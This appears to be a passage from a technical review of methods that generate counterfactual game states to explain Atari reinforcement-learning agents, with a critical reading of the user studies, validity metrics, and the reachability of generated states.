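The improvement from 57 to 90 percent is statistically significant, but the fall from 63 to 47 percent is not (p = 0.14). The study therefore doesn't show that real frames made people worse at the task, although Olson and colleagues conclude that no explanation is better than a bad one. The paper states elsewhere that the real frames significantly improved identification (p = 0.0009), but its own counts show a decline. A chi-square test on all three answers gives nearly the same p-value, but mainly because the number of people who answered "can't tell" rose from two to seven.

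The generated states worked because they changed other objects but never moved the blind agent's ship. The nearest real frames often showed the ship in a different position. These frames could also differ from the original in many other ways, since even 25 million frames may not contain a close match. Some showed many more aliens or a game that had just restarted.

Other differences between the conditions make it harder to credit the counterfactual states alone. The program picked the new action that gave the largest change for the generated states but the smallest for the real frames. Olson and colleagues did this to show each method at its best, because many new actions caused no visible change in the generated states. They also doubled $\lambda$ for the blind agent to make the changes easier to see, which may have made the motionless ship more noticeable. Participants also found the highlights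 and the final chart helpful. The 90 percent therefore reflects the whole set of tools, used by people who knew that one of the two agents was flawed.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaced this collection of networks with a simpler design based on StarGAN, a network that translates images between categories called domains. Such a network can turn a horse into a zebra without changing the meadow around it. In *GANterfactual-RL*, each domain contains the frames in which the agent takes one particular action, such as moving left or moving right, and the generator learns to translate frames between domains.

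The generator receives a frame $s$ and a new action $a'$. In training, it minimizes

$$L_G = L_{adv} - \lambda_{cls} \log D_{cls}\big(a' \mid G(s,a')\big) + \lambda_{rec}\, \lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$$

averaged over many frames and actions. The term $L_{adv}$ rewards frames that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. In the second term, $D_{cls}$ is another output of the discriminator, which learns to predict the action the agent takes in a given frame. This term rewards the generator if the new frame looks like one that leads to $a'$. The last term translates the new frame back to the original action $a$ and penalizes any difference from the original frame. It discourages needless changes, but not ones that the generator can undo on the way back.

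Unlike the earlier method, this one makes the new action a direct goal for the finished frame. But $D_{cls}$ only imitates the agent, so a frame that it matches to the new action may not lead the agent to choose that action. The advantage is that the method needs only the agent's chosen actions, so it works with any training algorithm. Huber and colleagues applied it to agents trained with DQN, A3C and ACER, another algorithm that learns both a policy and value estimates.

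They also prepared the training data more carefully, discarding frames in which the agent had acted at random, removing duplicates, and keeping an equal number of frames for each action. Without these steps, the share of pictures that worked fell from 59 to 45 percent for one agent.

### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Huber and colleagues measured three properties of counterfactual states. Validity is the share of generated frames in which the agent really chooses the intended action. Proximity and sparsity both measure how little the frame has changed:

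$$\text{proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s'\rVert_1}{255\,N}\qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s'\rVert_0}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of color values in the frame, three for each pixel. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the values that changed.

No single measure is enough. An unaltered frame has perfect proximity and sparsity but zero validity. An adversarial example can have high validity and a proximity close to 1, so good results on both don't mean a person would learn anything from the example.

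The table compares GANterfactual-RL with Olson and colleagues' method. The three Ms. Pacman agents had different rewards, and the two Space Invaders agents are from the study of the hidden ship.

| Agent | Validity, earlier method | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, earlier method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, normal reward | 28% | 59% | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Ms. Pacman, power pills only | 20% | 49% | 0.32 | 0.70 |
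| Ms. Pacman, survival only | 20% | 46% | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 17% | 53% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The earlier method did little better than chance. An agent choosing at random would take the intended action 20 percent of the time in Ms. Pacman, which has five actions, and 17 percent of the time in Space Invaders, which has six.

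Proximity was at least 0.99 for both methods in every case. These high scores are not very informative, because most of any Atari frame is background that neither method alters much. For the first Ms. Pacman agent, the earlier method changed 67 percent of the color values, but only by about three brightness levels on average. Loss clipping may be partly responsible, since it leaves such small errors uncorrected.

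### A test without motion

An important limitation of the validity figures is that Huber and colleagues tested the agents on input without motion. The agents receive four successive frames, but both methods generate only one, so the test used four copies of that frame. Objects that normally move, such as bullets and ghosts, therefore appeared stationary.

This can distort the results in either direction. An agent may ignore a correctly drawn bullet because the bullet isn't approaching, or it may change its action only because everything has stopped. Copying the unaltered frame four times and counting how often the action changes would show how much of the effect comes from the missing motion.

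Huber and colleagues reason that the newest frame usually influences the decision most. The filter weights in the zoo also suggest this, but an agent may still need the older frames to detect movement.

### How a method with low validity exposed a blind agent

The blind Space Invaders agent took the intended action in only 17 percent of the earlier method's frames, yet 27 of 30 people identified the agent using that method. These results are compatible because identifying the agent depended on which objects changed, not on whether the changes produced the intended action.

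Huber and colleagues trace this to the encoder, which drops only information that helps predict the action. An agent that can't see its ship chooses its actions without regard to the ship's position, so the position stays among the 16 numbers and the generator redraws the ship where it was. This happens even if the aliens' positions in the new frame don't change the agent's action. In the example that Huber and colleagues show, GANterfactual-RL likewise moved the normal agent's ship and left the blind agent's ship in place.

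Low validity matters more when someone wants to know how an object affects the agent. The statement "the agent would have gone left if this ghost had been farther away" is false if the agent still goes right in the generated frame. Anyone with access to the agent can run it on the generated frames and discard those where it doesn't take the intended action.

### Understanding what an agent is after

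Huber and colleagues ran a user study on such a task, with three Ms. Pacman agents that had different goals. One received the normal reward, under which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another received a reward only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue. The third received a point for every step it survived.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and divided them into three groups. Everyone saw five important frames for each agent and the action the agent took in each, with the frames selected by a variant of Amir and Amir's method. Two of the groups could also move a slider under each frame to blend it into a counterfactual state. Participants then chose up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, for a maximum of three points.

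| Explanation | People included | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |
| Method of Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 |
| None | 30 | 0.80 |

GANterfactual-RL was significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.001) and the earlier method (p = 0.038). Huber and colleagues had expected the earlier method to mislead people because of its low validity, but participants who used it scored higher than those given no explanation. Since they tested only for harm, they didn't establish that this gain was more than chance.

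The groups should be compared with caution because exclusions left them with different sizes. Each started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded those who wrote nonsense, finished far too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual state. The last rule could not apply to the group without explanations, which lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people. Those who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more careful on average, which would raise their score regardless of the explanations.

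Participants also had to choose which of two agents should play for them, once to score the most points and once to survive the longest. Neither kind of counterfactual state improved these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits a goal. For instance, an aggressive agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume that longer survival means a higher score.

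The explanations also did not make people more satisfied. After the first task, the group without explanations rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the group that saw the earlier method's frames. The GANterfactual-RL group was not more satisfied than either of these groups. Some participants complained about visual errors in the frames.

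*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reported better results on this point with a different kind of generated state. It describes a network that works backwards from the current situation to generate an earlier one in which the agent would have chosen the action a user wanted. These states helped people identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail, raised their satisfaction and trust, and reduced their mental effort.

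### Generating all four frames

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) addressed the missing motion by generating all four grayscale frames, plus a color version of the newest one for people to view. It also made two other changes to the StarGAN approach.

First, they replaced the imitation of the agent with the agent itself. During training, the agent receives the generated frames, and the generator is rewarded for raising the probability of the new action. This should increase validity, but it also gives the generator access to the agent's gradient, which is what produces adversarial examples. The generator could learn to flip the action by adding a faint pattern. A discriminator that rejects unrealistic frames makes this harder but may not prevent it.

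They also used a saliency map $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to its importance to the agent. An additional term penalizes changes to unimportant pixels:

$$L_{fuse} = \lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m)\rVert_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the two images. The penalty for changing a pixel with an importance of 0.9 is a tenth of the penalty for changing one with an importance of 0. This keeps the background intact but discourages some informative changes. For example, adding a shark to empty water might make a Seaquest agent turn around, but the penalty may be high because the water had little importance before the shark appeared.

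Samadi and colleagues tested the three methods on agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. The table shows the range of validity across the three agents.

| Game | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms. Pacman | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

SAFE-RL works almost perfectly in Pong, which has few objects and, in this test, only three actions. In the other two games, it succeeds about half the time or less.

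The method that came last in the earlier comparison has the highest figures here, but its pictures were not necessarily good. Samadi and colleagues found that its generator had overfitted on Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman and kept producing the same scenes. A generator that has memorized one scene for each action can reach 100 percent validity even if those scenes give no information about the frame a person asked about. The two sets of figures are also not directly comparable, because the agents and settings differed from those of Huber and colleagues.

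In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi and colleagues measure sparsity as the percentage of pixels changed, so lower values are better. In Pong, SAFE-RL changed 56 to 61 percent of the pixels, compared with 92 to 96 percent for the method of Olson and colleagues. In one example, the DQN agent was moving its paddle down, and SAFE-RL made it move up by drawing a ball closer to the paddle. For the same frame, the method of Olson and colleagues drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score.

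Samadi and colleagues ran no user study. They argue that sparser changes are easier to understand, and they cite the two earlier studies, neither of which tested their pictures, as evidence that counterfactual states help people.

### Other ways to ask what would have changed

Few researchers have worked on this problem. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts five methods that generate counterfactual states, among 54 works that explain an action by the features behind it. Three are by Olson, Huber and Samadi and their respective colleagues. The fourth applies predefined changes, and the fifth searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the new state. User studies are also uncommon in the wider field, appearing in 55 of 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied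 counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, can draw more convincing frames. *Look Back* (2026) trains one on Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Given what happened after one action, the model generates what would have happened after another, while keeping chance events the same. This shows the consequences of an action, whereas a counterfactual state shows what would have led the agent to choose it. The method is intended to train better agents.

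Removing an object from a real frame requires no generator. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a network, VisionMask, to mark the parts of a frame that support each action. When a Seaquest agent received only the marked parts on a plain background, it chose the same action as it did with the full frame 99.6 percent of the time. Zuo and colleagues then erased marked objects and ran the agent again. In one frame, the agent was firing while a shark followed its submarine, and VisionMask had marked both the shark and the oxygen gauge. When they erased the shark, the agent stopped firing.

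Erasing an object gives direct evidence about the agent, because the agent receives the edited frame and everything else stays the same. In the earlier example, a researcher could also separate the effect of the gauge from that of the blinking submarine by erasing only one of them. But erasing can't show how the agent would react to a new shark, or to the same shark a little higher up. The erasure may also be a larger change than was needed to alter the action.

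Zuo and colleagues tested only the marked images on people, not the edited frames. More than 89 percent of 63 participants said the markings helped them understand the agent's decisions, but the study did not test whether their understanding improved. In the Ms. Pacman study, the people who understood the agents best were no more satisfied than the others.

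## Whether generated states could occur in the game

One of the Seaquest frames that Olson and colleagues generated shows two player submarines, although the player never has more than one. If an agent turns left in such a frame, its choice is hard to interpret, because nothing in its training prepared it for that situation. Four properties of a generated frame are easy to confuse:

- It looks real if a person would take it for a screenshot of the game.
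- It is new if no recorded frame matches it.
- It is legal if the game's memory can hold a situation that produces it.
- It is reachable if some sequence of joystick actions leads to it from the start of a game.

Every reachable state is legal, but the table shows that the properties can otherwise come apart.

| Seaquest frame | Looks real | New | Legal | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame from the recording | yes | no | yes | yes |
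| Six divers aboard, which this agent never achieved | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Submarine on the seabed with completely full oxygen | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Two player submarines | at a glance | yes | no | no |

The game can draw everything in the seabed frame. But no player could reach that state, because oxygen falls at a constant rate and some of it is gone by the time the submarine has dived that far. A researcher could in principle create the state by editing the emulator's memory.

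Whether a state occurs in play also depends on the agent. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into on-policy states, which the agent visits in its own play, off-policy states, which are reachable but lie outside its usual behavior, and unreachable states. Witty and colleagues built an adjustable version of the Atari game Amidar because testing an agent on unreachable states requires a simulator that can produce them.

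An Atari agent observes four frames at once, so the question is whether all four could occur together in the game. Four copies of a frame that could occur may not be a possible observation, because a torpedo in flight would move between frames.

### Legal and real-looking are different

The second submarine probably comes from a conflict between the generator's inputs. The 16 numbers describing the frame can imply one position for the submarine, while the altered action probabilities imply another. Olson and colleagues explain that drawing a submarine in both places was the generator's best prediction from those inputs.

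People can spot this error because they control only one submarine. Seaquest also allows only one of the player's torpedoes on the screen at a time, but this rule is less obvious, and a viewer who had played for five minutes might well accept a frame with two. Ratings of realism can't be used to detect such errors because they record only viewers' impressions, which are not very reliable. In Olson and colleagues' study, even real frames averaged only 4.97 out of 6.

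A generated frame can also look wrong but show an ordinary game situation. In one of the Q\*bert examples, the generator moved the character higher up the pyramid and drew it imperfectly.

### What the novelty test measured

Rupprecht and colleagues tested whether their generator produces new states by comparing each sampled state with the closest training frame, measured by mean squared error. They counted a pixel as different if a color channel differed by more than 25 percent. Of the samples, 73 percent differed in more than 20 percent of the pixels, 16 percent in more than 30 percent, and 1 percent in more than half.

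Generated states differed in 25 percent of their pixels on average. Rupprecht and colleagues consider this high because the frames share a common layout of road, buildings and sky. That layout fits their driving simulator, so the figure probably doesn't apply to Atari.

The test is good evidence that the generator had not memorized its training frames, as Samadi and colleagues found another generator had done. Two measurements that Rupprecht and colleagues don't report would make the result easier to interpret. If new frames from ordinary driving also differ from their nearest training frame in 25 percent of their pixels, the generated states are no more unusual than those frames. If a training frame differs almost as much from its reconstruction, the test mostly measures blur and wrong colors.

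Pixel differences can't show whether a generated frame could occur in the game, because a frame can break the game's rules with very few pixels. If a submarine covers 40 of an Atari frame's 7,056 pixels, adding an illegal second one to a recorded frame changes only 0.6 percent of it. A legal frame with a different background color could differ from the recorded frame in most of its pixels.

For Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues compared one generated high-stakes frame with two training frames. The training frame closest by squared error was not very informative, because the background dominates that measure. The one closest by target function showed the submarine in a similar situation with enemies in different places. The comparison is evidence of novelty, as they claim, but it also suggests that a viewer could have learned much the same from that recorded frame, which certainly occurred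 in the game.

### How far a search should go

In any search over generated states, a penalty that keeps the search close to recorded frames means it will find little that a program couldn't retrieve by applying the target function to the recording. But a search that can go further may find inputs that the agent will never encounter. The agent still outputs Q-values for these inputs, but training never corrected those values, so an extreme one may have no consequences in the game.

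Rupprecht and colleagues reply that unseen states matter when an agent will be used in conditions its training did not include. Generating them lets a user look for problems without having to simulate every situation or collect data on it. This argument applies well to self-driving cars, but their own driving experiment supports it only partly because the generated frames never showed the dangerous situation itself.

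The argument is weaker for an agent that will only play the same Atari game from the start. It is somewhat stronger if someone else might play the first minute and then hand over the controls, but every state the agent inherits this way is still reachable.

Legal but unreachable states can also help researchers test what an agent responds to. For example, a state that places the agent on the seabed with a full oxygen gauge can show whether it responds to the gauge or to its depth. Because the state can't be reached in play, the result doesn't predict a failure there.

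### Getting to unseen states by acting

The simplest way to guarantee that a state is reachable is to take it from recorded play, but the recording may not contain what the researcher needs, as happened with Olson and colleagues' 25 million frames. They doubt that any recording could be large enough for a complex game. Their generator needed only a tenth of those frames to produce meaningful counterfactual states.

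Another way is to steer the agent into new states, as Frost and colleagues did with their exploration program. They point out that sampling uniformly from all conceivable states would produce many that no agent could reach, whereas a state reached by valid actions is reachable by definition.

They also work out when this helps to predict behavior in a new environment. It should help if the only change is that the agent starts in a different room, one it could have walked to in training. It should help too if a change, such as a missing piece of wall, hardly affects how the agent perceives its surroundings, or if the rules change in only a few places. It can't be expected to help if the new states were unreachable in training or if the rules change everywhere.

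The evidence that explored states help people is weak. In the task where Frost and colleagues found an advantage, participants had to pick the agent's real behavior from three videos. They chose correctly 36 percent of the time after seeing explored states, compared with 15 percent after critical states and 4 percent after random ones. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so the advantage of explored states was mostly that they didn't mislead people. Each group had only ten people. The exploration program was also written by hand for a simple grid world, and an Atari game would need one that learns.

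### Searching the game itself

Because the emulator can save and restore states, a search for critical states could run in the game instead of in a latent space. The program would restore a saved state, try several actions, apply the target function to the agent's outputs in each resulting state, and continue from the best ones. Bellemare and colleagues' look-ahead player searched in a similar way but used the game's score instead of the target function. Such a search can't follow a gradient, so it has to try many actions, but it provides the actions that led to each state, and the game can continue from there.

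*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) applies a related method to *Super Mario Bros.* A program searches for a way through a level by trying one action after another and backing up whenever Mario dies. It records the boundary states along the successful route, where Mario can still survive but at least one action makes death certain.

This definition captures high stakes without using the agent's Q-values, so it can cover dangers that the agent doesn't recognize. A target function computed from the agent's outputs may miss these dangers.

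If the game is partly random, trying an action once is not enough. To observe an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, the program has to repeat the action

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

times. For an outcome with a probability of 10 percent and a confidence of 90 percent, that means 22 repetitions.

To test an agent, the program replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, then lets the agent play for 40 steps. Tappler and colleagues tested double DQN agents with three different sets of actions. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, died in about 10 percent of the tests, while the least safe, which had the largest set of actions, died in about 38 percent. The agents could have survived, since the recorded route continues safely from each of these states. Starting a little before or after the boundary state exposed failures that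 the basic tests had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a cluster.

These tests show that an agent can fail in a reachable state, but not that it would ever get there by itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoid this problem by searching only among starting conditions that the environment produces, such as the shape of a race track or the initial posture of a simulated humanoid. They train a network to predict which conditions lead to failure. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They then draw many starting conditions at random and run the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.

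| Median number of episodes to find a failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways similar to the final version. If the final agent has a new kind of flaw, the predictor may direct the search away from it.

Uesato and colleagues can also estimate how often the agent would fail in normal use, which a generated frame can't reveal. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the environment produces condition $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability that the search tests it, the estimated failure rate is

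$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in a condition that the search tests 100 times as often as the environment produces it therefore counts as only a hundredth of a failure. Atari games vary little at the start, so using this method on them would probably require saved moments from the middle of games as starting conditions.

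### Does generating the tests help?

A generator can also propose conditions for a simulator to run. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random testing and four others. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into numbers that describe a starting condition. Each method had 12 hours to make an agent fail in three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving through a simulated city. MDPFuzz, a method that quickly alters earlier conditions, found the most failures.

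| Distinct failures found | Hill | Walking | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| Diffusion generator | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |

The generator did much worse than random testing on the two simpler tasks, both because it was slower and because a smaller share of its tests ended in failure. In city driving, the hardest task, it found somewhat more failures than random testing and the widest variety of any method. The failures MDPFuzz found there were mostly alike. A generator may therefore be worth using only in complex environments, where random conditions cover little of what can happen.

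In some legal conditions, no agent could succeed, so Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded in the same condition. This check also discards difficult but possible conditions in which both agents fail. It would suit Atari well because a second agent could play on from any saved moment, though not from a generated frame.

### Counterfactuals the agent can reach

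The same idea can produce counterfactual states. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) starts from the current state and searches the futures that the agent's actions could lead to for one in which the agent would choose the action a person asked about. The explanation then includes a route as well as a state, for example that if you walk around the tree first, the agent will shoot.

The program builds a tree in which each branch is an action, and it expands promising or little-explored branches first. It scores each sequence of actions $A$ from state $x$ towards the desired action $a'$ as follows, with lower scores being better:

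$$L = \alpha R(x,A) + \beta F(x,A) + \gamma S(x,A,a')$$

$R$ is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take all of these actions. If the agent would take three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, $F$ is about 0.35. $S$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent then chooses $a'$. The program estimates this last probability by running the sequence ten times, since chance events can change its outcome.

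Gajcin and Dusparic compared *RACCER* with GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues' image translation method, in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon behind trees and walls. In the other, Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice to reach a goal.

| | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, *RACCER* | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, *RACCER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
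| Legal states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent takes the intended action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Distance in actions (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

*RACCER*'s perfect scores follow from its design, since it obeys the rules of the environment and discards any state in which the agent takes a different action. GANterfactual-RL's results in Frozen Lake are the clearest measured example of legal but unreachable states. All of its states were legal, but their average distance was 1, the score for states that don't appear in the tree of possible futures.

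One likely reason is that a generator can change things the agent can't. In the dragon world, GANterfactual-RL often added or removed trees and walls, which the agent can't control. Such a state could still occur in another playthrough. *RACCER* requires a state to be reachable from the present moment, a stricter condition than being reachable from the start.

Because of this strictness, *RACCER* left some questions unanswered. In the dragon world, it found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action. In Frozen Lake, it failed to find an existing counterfactual in only 5 of 400 cases, but it answered only 44 percent of the questions when the agent was poorly trained.

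Gajcin and Dusparic also tested the explanations on people, using the dragon world. Excluding those who failed attention checks, 63 participants saw *RACCER*'s states and 58 saw GANterfactual-RL's. When they then predicted the agent's action in new situations, the *RACCER* group was right 76.2 percent of the time and the other group 70.9 percent, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.0185). *RACCER* did not help people choose the agent that suited a given goal. Its group chose correctly 53 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the other group and 50 percent for guessing. The study had no group without explanations, so it didn't measure how much either method helped compared with no explanation.

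This kind of search would be much harder in Atari. With 18 actions, there are almost 1.9 million possible sequences of five decisions, which cover only a third of a second of play. A longer search would also make the explanation harder to read, because sharks and enemy submarines keep moving while the agent acts. After two seconds, nearly every object is somewhere else, and a person can't tell which difference changed the agent's choice. In Atari, a counterfactual state that is easy to reach may often not be one that changes very little.

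Researchers can also search for better actions instead of a different state. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) look for the smallest change to a recorded sequence of actions that would have earned more reward. They ran the altered sequences in simulators for insulin dosing and for landing a spacecraft, so every resulting state is reachable in those simulators. The result shows what the agent should have done, but not which states it treats as critical.

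### World models as a source of test states

A world model combines features of a generator and an emulator. The generators in the Atari studies turn a list of numbers into a single moment, with no action before it and nothing after it. A world model receives recent frames and an action, and predicts the next frame. Feeding its predictions back in produces a sequence that an agent can play. The agent then receives frames that show movement, and each generated state comes with the actions that led to it from a recorded state.

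Those actions show only that the state is reachable in the model. Prediction errors accumulate, so the same actions may not lead to that state in the game. Replaying them in the emulator would test this, although chance events may turn out differently.

*Look Back*, which studies counterfactuals in Chrome Dino, describes a way to keep chance events fixed. Its diffusion world model turns random noise into the next frame, given the previous frames and an action. The method runs this process backwards on a recorded frame to recover the noise that would have produced it. It then runs the process forwards from the same noise with a different action, so that the dinosaur jumps, for example, while the same cactus approaches.

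This preserved the obstacles much better than generating the next frame from fresh noise, with a pixel error on them of 2.34 compared with 9.57. The images also scored better on a standard measure of realism, at 15.94 against 37.72, where lower is better. Neither measure directly tests whether the states could occur in the game, although keeping the recorded obstacles removes one opportunity to generate impossible ones.

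*Look Back* uses its model to train agents, not to search for states that a trained agent rates as critical. Seo, Xu, Choromanski and their respective colleagues use world models to test agents for robots and vehicles, but they look for failures rather than large gaps between an agent's Q-values. Applying a target function to an Atari world model would be a natural next step, since the gradient could pass through the model to the noise, as it does in Seo and colleagues' driving experiments.

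The benefit would be smaller for Atari than for robots, however. A robot can't return to an earlier moment, so a learned model may be the only practical way to try something else. An Atari emulator can already restore an earlier state exactly and try a different action, so a world model would mainly add gradients to guide the search. The emulator could then check every state the search produces, much as Xu and colleagues ran their world model's suggestions in the real simulator.
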